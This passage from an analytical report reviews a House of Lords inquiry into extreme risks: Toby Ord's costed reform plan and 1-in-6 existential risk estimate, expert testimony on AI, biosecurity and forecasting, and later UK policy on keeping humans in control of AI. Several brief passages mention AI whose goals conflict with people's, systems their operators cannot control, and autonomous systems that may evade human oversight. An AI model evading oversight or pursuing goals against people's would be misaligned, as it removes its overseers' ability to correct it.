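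The second line would be a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, who would take over the NSRA and have an office of 11 people, including the adviser. The third would be an independent institute outside government, with a staff of 13 and able to raise its own money. The deputy adviser would report both to the Cabinet Secretary and to a committee chaired by the institute's head.

The price was £8.26 million a year, with £4.12 million for the three lines and £4.14 million for the first changes they made. This is very cheap, mainly because it pays for people, 48 of them by Ord's staffing tables. Several of the larger ideas, including a fund for AI computing power, genetic sequencing of undiagnosed infections in the NHS and improvements to the grid, had no costing yet.

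Ord also said that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in working in the new bodies, which made the plan more practical. But private donors with firm views about which risks matter could then help to fund the institute whose head would oversee a senior official. Ord did not discuss this difficulty.

### The one-in-six estimate

Ord supported his submission with an estimate from his book *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 1 in 6. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, highest at 1 in 10. He estimated 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, 1 in 50 for other human-made risks, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes,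 at 1 in 10,000.

If the risks are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, which Ord rounded to 1 in 6. Without AI the total falls to about 1 in 11, so a reader who disagrees with him about AI should also disagree with the total. He put the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000. Covid was therefore good evidence for his claim that Britain planned badly, but little evidence for or against his 1 in 6 estimate.

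Ord called the figures "rough personal estimates" and said that other experts would differ. They are degrees of belief, since there is no record of past human extinctions to count. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that the evidence is too weak to support estimates like these. Ord had already answered a version of this objection in his book, where he wrote that phrases like "grave risk" mean different things to different readers, and that his numbers should be right to within an order of magnitude, though any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

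Other forecasters give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) put it at 1%. The comparison is inexact, because Ord's estimate covers a longer period and includes catastrophes that leave survivors. But the bottom of his range, a third of his total, is just under 6%, so the specialists' median is close to it and the superforecasters' is well below it. Hilton's warning about speculative likelihoods also applies to these forecasts.

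The case for Ord's reforms doesn't depend much on the number being right. If the true chance were 1 in 600, a hundred times lower, and the catastrophe killed everyone, the toll would still average about 1,100 British deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth about £2 million, roughly what the government assumes for road safety, his scheme would pay for itself by reducing the risk by 0.4%. It is harder to say whether 48 people could do that, and Ord offered no evidence on it.

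### Shared sources and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

These submissions are not independent of each other. One of Ord's annexes consists of excerpts from Hilton and Baylon's paper, including the criticism of the NSRA and the "100 fatalities", so Ord and Hilton's agreement about the NSRA rests on the same research. Another annex contains recommendations from experts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, and at CSER.

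The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, is not listed in its own name among the committee's witnesses. It is connected to the inquiry through Ord, who was a lead author of its report *Future Proof* with its chief executive, Angus Mercer. *Future Proof* came out in June 2021, the month of the committee's last hearing, and also recommended a Chief Risk Officer for government. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the CSER submission, and Cassidy Nelson, who gave oral evidence, later joined the Centre, but they gave evidence as members of CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute respectively.

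Like the Centre, the committee recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer, but the idea could easily have come from elsewhere. Many companies have a chief risk officer, and the passage of the House of Lords report that argues for the post cites other people, among them Sir Oliver Letwin and Sir David Spiegelhalter, who had asked for an independent body. It does not cite *Future Proof*, Ord or Hilton.

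### What the committee adopted and what changed

The committee agreed with much of the criticism of the NSRA, but here too it mostly cited other witnesses. It found the two-year horizon unsuitable for both slow-moving and unlikely risks, and said the chart of likelihood against impact could create false confidence. It cited CSER on methods of looking ahead and on the need for international agreements.

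The committee did not adopt Ord's proposal for eight units or his proposal for a deputy adviser, and it wanted the CCS to continue producing the NSRA. Its definition of extreme risk was much broader than CSER's and included regional disasters.

| Criticism | The committee's proposal, 2021 | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year horizon | Five years, reassessed annually, with a 15-year view of chronic, unlikely and the most significant risks | Five years for non-malicious risks, still two for malicious ones |
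| One worst-case scenario | Several scenarios where a risk could take different forms | One main scenario, with notes on variations |
| Impact scale stops at 5 | An additional chart of impact against vulnerability | Scale still stops at 5 |
| Risks assessed separately | Planning for common consequences, and scenarios where one failure causes others | The Lords committee of 2026 still found plans dealing with one emergency at a time |
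| Too much secrecy | Publish the Official-Sensitive version, except where national security is directly at risk | 89 risks in the public register of 2023, up from 38 in 2020 |

Most of these changes came with the 2022 NSRA and the public register that followed in August 2023. The government also began to treat chronic risks separately and published an analysis of them in July 2025. It is hard to say how much the committee influenced these changes, because the government had already promised in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported, to review the NSRA's method. The government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine that method.

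AI received far more money than Ord had asked for. In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

The 2023 register also replaced pandemic influenza with a more general respiratory pandemic, which could cause up to 840,000 deaths. This corrected the mistake of planning for one virus. On Hilton's extended scale, a pandemic of that size would be at level 9, but the register puts it at level 5.

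## Expert opinion given in person on technology, biology and foresight

The committee heard most of its oral evidence on AI in one session of about 75 minutes, on 13 January 2021. It had said in an advance notice, the House of Lords' *What are the most significant technological risks facing society?* (2021), that it would ask about emerging technologies, society's growing dependence on them and whether the UK was managing the risks. The four witnesses were Stephen Cave, head of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge; Simon Beard of CSER; Caroline Gorski, director of R2 Data Labs, the data and AI unit of Rolls-Royce; and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

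The four witnesses could not represent a whole field, and they gave few figures. They mostly offered ways of thinking about a risk that did not fit well in the NSRA.

### AI and the steam engine

In the House of Lords transcript, Cave complained that the government's assessment dealt with digital technology under two headings, cyberattacks and disinformation. He compared AI to steam power, saying that a committee studying the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding engines and people catching their hands in the gears. It would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, the rapid growth of cities, and the rise of communism and fascism.

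He also thought that the assessment mixed up causes and effects. A flood or civil unrest is a bad outcome, while a cyberattack is something that may or may not lead to one. Putting them all on one chart was like comparing "apples and tractors". He suggested a different order of work:

1. The government chooses a small number of outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, civil unrest or the failure of the democratic process.
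2. Every department says what could make each outcome likelier, including AI and other new technologies.
3. Officials look at how these causes might combine.

For the third step, Cave used the example of the storming of the US Capitol the week before. Online disinformation had already fuelled the movement behind it. He asked the peers to imagine the same politics after driverless lorries had put a few million truck drivers out of work.

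This approach is useful because an engineer can say whether, and how, automating the power grid makes a blackout more likely, whereas nobody can give a sensible likelihood score to "AI". Cave was worried about that kind of change because automation can make a critical system harder to understand and oversee.

Someone has to think of an outcome before anyone can ask what might cause it. A committee in 1821 could have listed war and riots, but could hardly have listed fascism. The NSRA also makes one department responsible for each risk, an arrangement Cave agreed was "crucial". If AI appears only as a contributing cause, no department has to plan for a failure of AI itself, such as a system that its operators cannot control. Toby Ord's proposed AI unit would have made one body responsible for AI.

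### What a security assessment leaves out

Beard thought the important word in "National Security Risk Assessment" was "security". Beard said a security approach treats risks as events that come from outside in the near future. It gives a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to systemic risks, which build up from how a whole system works. It also keeps the assessment secret, so other researchers cannot review it.

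Beard gave two examples. A CSER analysis had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when buying them, but only under current conditions. The ministry did not consider how they would interact with the technologies of ten, twenty or thirty years later, when the equipment might still be in use. The second example was the 2018 Biological Security Strategy, which Beard said had recommended general protection against many diseases, including stockpiles of protective equipment and better laboratories. The NSRA's separate entries then led planners to concentrate on influenza.

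The influenza example is better evidence than the defence analysis, because Roger Hargreaves had described the same narrow planning from inside government. Beard gave no details of the defence analysis, so a reader of the transcript can't judge it.

### Fair, trustworthy and safe

Rolls-Royce had used AI to monitor aircraft engines since about 1999 and now wanted robots to inspect engine components, but it had to be able to trust them at least as much as human inspectors. Gorski's team there wrote a set of checks, the Aletheia Framework, which the company made freely available in December 2020. She told the committee that public discussion of AI ethics was mostly about fairness and neglected two other questions.

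| Property | What it means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The system's results do not reinforce existing prejudice | It treats some groups worse than others |
| Trustworthiness | Its developers can assure users that it behaves as expected throughout its life | It "drifts" as it learns, and its outputs change |
| Safety | Its results do not harm people or the planet, physically or otherwise | It works as designed and still does damage |

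Trustworthiness does not guarantee the other two, because a system can work exactly as programmed and still do appalling things. Gorski counted psychological, political and economic damage as safety problems, so for her the question applied as much to YouTube as to Tesla.

The distinction is useful to a government, because a company's assurance that its product works as intended doesn't show that the product is safe. Her method for checking trustworthiness is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on knowing what outputs to expect. That is feasible for a machine that looks for cracks in a component, but much less so for one that writes text on any subject.

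Thornhill had been trying out GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He found it "quite phenomenal" at producing plausible text and expected such systems to multiply disinformation. His forecast, made nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, was the most specific one about AI in the session.

He also warned the peers not to assume that AI experts agree. On existential risk, he placed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger very seriously, at one end of a spectrum and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other, but he did not say how many experts were near each end. Beard added that teaching the public about AI was like teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when physicists were still working it out. Little else in the session dealt with existential risk from AI, although Ord ranked it first and one of the four witnesses worked on existential risk.

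Cave gave one of the few sets of figures, from a survey in which his centre and the BBC asked roughly 1,000 people how they would describe AI to a friend. About 40% gave a fairly accurate answer, 25% mentioned robots and 12% gave an emotional response such as "scary robots". When Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the government was prepared for cyberattacks, Thornhill replied that he had "absolutely no idea", and Gorski would not discuss her company's cybersecurity in public.

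### Engineered diseases

Three weeks later the committee questioned three biosecurity researchers, who identified more specific gaps (House of Lords, 3 February 2021). Cassidy Nelson, of the Future of Humanity Institute, had also sent written evidence with Gregory Lewis (RSK0045). She told the peers that laboratories can order custom-made DNA, which could be used to engineer a virus. Companies screened these orders only voluntarily, and nobody oversaw the industry.

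Nelson also worried about dual-use research, which is meant to do good but could help someone do harm. The 2018 strategy had mentioned giving a minister oversight of it, but as far as she knew no minister had the job. Journal editors had told her institute that they did not know how to assess the risks of a paper. People argued about dangerous research after it was public, and she wanted checks when a funder considers a grant, during the experiments and before publication.

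Catherine Rhodes, of CSER, explained why older controls no longer work well. Export rules cover equipment and materials, but a researcher can now send a genetic sequence abroad as data. Scientists publish the sequences of pathogens openly because other scientists need them to fight epidemics.

Lord Rees doubted that the rules could be enforced. One or two people could cause a catastrophe from an unregistered laboratory, and he feared that the rules would work no better than the world's drug and tax laws. Nelson accepted that some people would get through, but said that if each step is difficult enough, far fewer people will be able to complete them all.

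That is a good reason to add obstacles, even if they can't be enforced perfectly. How much they would improve safety depends on how many people want to cause such harm and how skilled those people are, and no witness had an estimate. Having fewer potential attackers makes an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the harm that the worst attack could do.

Opi Outhwaite, a legal scholar at St Mary's University, said the strategy had treated new diseases from wildlife as something that would emerge in other countries and stay there. Britain had no general system for monitoring disease in wild animals, partly because nobody owns them. She also thought Britain had responded to Covid in reverse order, since it was introducing border controls a year into the pandemic. Biosecurity starts by keeping a disease out, then checks people and goods at the border, and only then tries to contain the disease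 inside the country.

Nelson wanted a permanent body to assess and prepare for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Outhwaite wanted Britain to use its departure from the European Union to replace fragmented rules with a single legal approach, as New Zealand had done in the 1990s. Rhodes wanted capacities that would help in many kinds of crisis, such as health workers with local connections.

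The second paragraph of the committee's report quotes Nelson as saying that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon are "rapidly progressing". She had used those words about technology in synthetic biology and other disciplines, while arguing that nobody fully understood the deliberate threats. The committee's version is a fair inference, but it is more alarming than her original statement.

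### Types of risk and the limits of forecasting

At the second session, in December 2020, the committee asked how a government should compare such different dangers. Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, thought multiplying likelihood by impact hid too much. According to the House of Lords transcript, he sorted risks by what people know about them and how people react to them, and named most of the types after figures from Greek myth.

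| Type | Likelihood and impact | Renn's example or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Likelihood unknown, impact very high | Collapse of the internet; build in spare capacity and variety |
| Not named in the session | Likelihood known, impact unknown | The millennium computer bug; plan to contain the damage |
| Cassandra | Both high, but nobody acts | Growing inequality |
| Medusa | Both low, but people are afraid | Vaccination |
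| Pythia | Both uncertain | Take precautions |

Renn's types of risk are helpful because they suggest different responses. If nobody knows when a disaster will come, for example, it makes sense to strengthen whatever it would hit. But the types are loosely defined. Renn first described Damocles risks as having an unknown likelihood, and later as having a very low one. AI would probably be a Pythia risk if experts are as divided as Thornhill said. The advice to "take precautions" also doesn't specify how many or at what cost.

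Piers Millett, a colleague of Nelson's, said that governments pay too much attention to likelihood and forget that some rare events are too large to ignore. He cited a 2019 report to the World Health Organization in which the government rated its capacity to carry out the international health regulations at 93% of the required level. The score came just before Covid, and it suggests that a country can do well on a checklist and still be unprepared.

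David Alexander, who was both a witness and the committee's adviser, concentrated on cascades, in which one failure causes others. For example, a storm surge might tear the top off a landfill site and spread toxic material across the countryside, and a power cut stops water and fuel pumps. Alexander thought the public register did not connect such risks, but suspected that a secret document connected them better. Alexander had read three pages of that document in a corridor, while an official made sure nobody photographed it.

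Much of the expert evidence about the NSRA was limited because few of the outside researchers had read the assessment itself, though they could criticise the published register and the method. Some of their numbers were also judgements with no calculation behind them. Alexander put the overlap between planning for influenza and planning for a disease like SARS at "at least 95%", but did not say how to measure it. If that figure is even roughly right, planning for the wrong virus explains little of what went wrong in 2020, and the failure to carry out the plans explains much more.

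Beard said there is evidence that trained "superforecasters" can predict events well about 12 months ahead, but knew of no real evidence that any individual does better than another beyond that point. Horizon scanning therefore pools knowledge. An organiser brings together people who know different things, makes sure they hear each other, and uses a structured process to reach a common judgement. It fails if everyone defers to the most senior expert. Beard's main request was that government publish how it did its horizon scanning, so that people it had left out could say so. CSER researchers led by Clarissa Rios Rojas sent the committee a separate written summary of these methods.

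The 12-month limit on forecasting matters less for risks with a record of past events. Geologists can estimate how often a volcano erupts, even if they can't say in which year it will. New technologies have no such record, so even the NSRA's two-year likelihood scores for them extend further than Beard thought forecasters could predict. For these technologies, the 15-year view that the committee later proposed would have to rely more on scenarios than on probabilities.

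### Telling the public

Sir David Spiegelhalter, the Cambridge statistician, objected that it was not clear what the public was supposed to do with the National Risk Register. In the House of Lords transcript for 28 April 2021, he said that the government "dribbled out" each edition without publicity, and that nobody knew how well readers understood it. He found the 2017 edition incomprehensible and the 2020 one "hugely better", though he noted that his centre had helped to design it.

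He also disliked the single worst-case scenario. He had learned from work on volcanic ash that planners were dealing with a range of possible events, and he wanted the register to show that range and how confident the assessors were. He had said this in an official review ten years earlier, and as far as he could see, nobody had taken notice.

The other witnesses focused more on what people do with a warning than on the document. Duncan Shaw, of Manchester University, thought most citizens did not know their area had a risk register, and wanted planners to discuss it with communities in person. Brooke Rogers, a behavioural scientist at King's College London, wanted leaders to explain which options they had rejected and why.

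Carina Fearnley of University College London argued for formal warning systems, but her main example showed how they can fail. In Japan in 2011, many people obeyed the tsunami warning and climbed official evacuation structures. The designers had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8, but this one was magnitude 9. Many of those people died, although some could have reached higher ground.

Renn cited a study of 64 countries by a Dutch researcher, whom the transcript names as van Gaal. It found that people followed the rules most where they believed their government was acting for the public good. This fits Spiegelhalter's advice that officials should try to be trustworthy rather than trusted.

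### The novelists

Thornhill told the committee in January that technologies combine in ways nobody foresees, and wondered whether science-fiction writers might be better guides to this than policy analysts. At the end of the session, Arbuthnot said the committee would question some such writers and asked Thornhill to suggest questions. On 26 May it heard from Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton. Arbuthnot told them that politicians "suffer from a lack of imagination", according to the House of Lords transcript.

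Harris, the most sceptical person in the room, said that inviting novelists was the last thing he would do and that he could think of nothing "more likely to waste time". He said science fiction had predicted holidays in space but missed the personal computer. He also said he would have hesitated to put the attacks of 11 September 2001 in a novel, because readers might have found them unbelievable or thought he had given someone the idea.

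The writers described some concrete scenarios. Hamilton asked who would regulate home printers that could make steel guns or drugs, and who was checking what companies put into orbit. Harris recalled the tanker drivers' dispute of 2000, when a fairly small number of people emptied petrol stations and supermarket shelves. Tchaikovsky was less afraid of robots rebelling than of people using them to do terrible things and then blaming a malfunction.

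Their best exchange was about whether global connections make the world stronger or weaker. Hamilton pointed to the ship that had blocked the Suez Canal that spring. It had disrupted global trade, but he thought such a wide web would buckle and twist before it broke. Tchaikovsky answered with the end of the Bronze Age, when the trading states of the eastern Mediterranean depended on each other, faced the same troubles at the same time and had nobody left to ask for help. Both could be right, because connections let others send supplies when a disaster hits one place but are much less useful when it hits everyone at once.

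This evidence was worth an hour of the committee's time and would be useful to someone designing an emergency exercise, but it included no guidance on which scenario to prepare for first.

### New posts or better co-ordination

When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether technological risks required more central control, Cave said "perhaps", but added that the Cabinet Office already had oversight and he would not have thought it needed strengthening. He saw the problem as co-ordination. Most witnesses who addressed the question wanted a new body or post. Renn proposed a national risk council with experts from many disciplines, which he said the Netherlands had adopted and Germany had been slower to accept. Millett and Nelson wanted a biosecurity institution. Fearnley asked for a national agency, and Spiegelhalter for a chief risk officer or "some body, person, thing, agency" with a high profile.

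The agreement was weaker than it looks from the numbers. Millett and Nelson came from the same institute and had been developing the same idea. The committee also asked every panel for one recommendation, and a new organisation is easy to recommend. Rhodes was more cautious, warning that bodies founded during a pandemic might stay focused on it.

Even so, Cave's view is hard to reconcile with the record on biosecurity. Lord Browne said that the board in charge of the 2018 strategy had apparently met twice in two years. Rhodes noted that the strategy had one page on implementation, compared with about a third of its American counterpart. Formal arrangements for co-ordination had not been enough. Cave's argument is stronger on his main subject, how government identifies risks, since departments could pool what they know about AI without a new agency.

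### AI in the report and in later policy

The committee named AI among the case studies it had heard, but the contents list of its report has no heading or box on the subject, while biological security, horizon scanning and Renn's classification each have a box. The committee wanted government to stop concentrating on separate risks and build resilience against many of them, with plans for the consequences they share. This is close to Cave's general approach of starting from outcomes, but Alexander, Rhodes and the CSER researchers had argued along similar lines, so it can't be credited to the technology session alone.

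In January 2023 Rees told the House of Lords that the country remained "in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats". The public register published that August discussed AI as a chronic risk, one that lasts and affects many other risks, instead of scoring it as a single event. Cave had argued for much the same treatment.

Since then, officials and politicians have paid more attention to AI as a danger in its own right. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5 on possible future risks from autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate in the House of Lords by asking ministers to protect the country from superintelligence, including the risk of extinction. He feared there might be only five years to do it. Cave's scheme handles this kind of risk worst, because AI would cause the disaster itself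 rather than be one influence on a familiar kind of disaster.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) set out a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which places responsibility for the subject at the centre of government for as long as prime ministers keep the committee.
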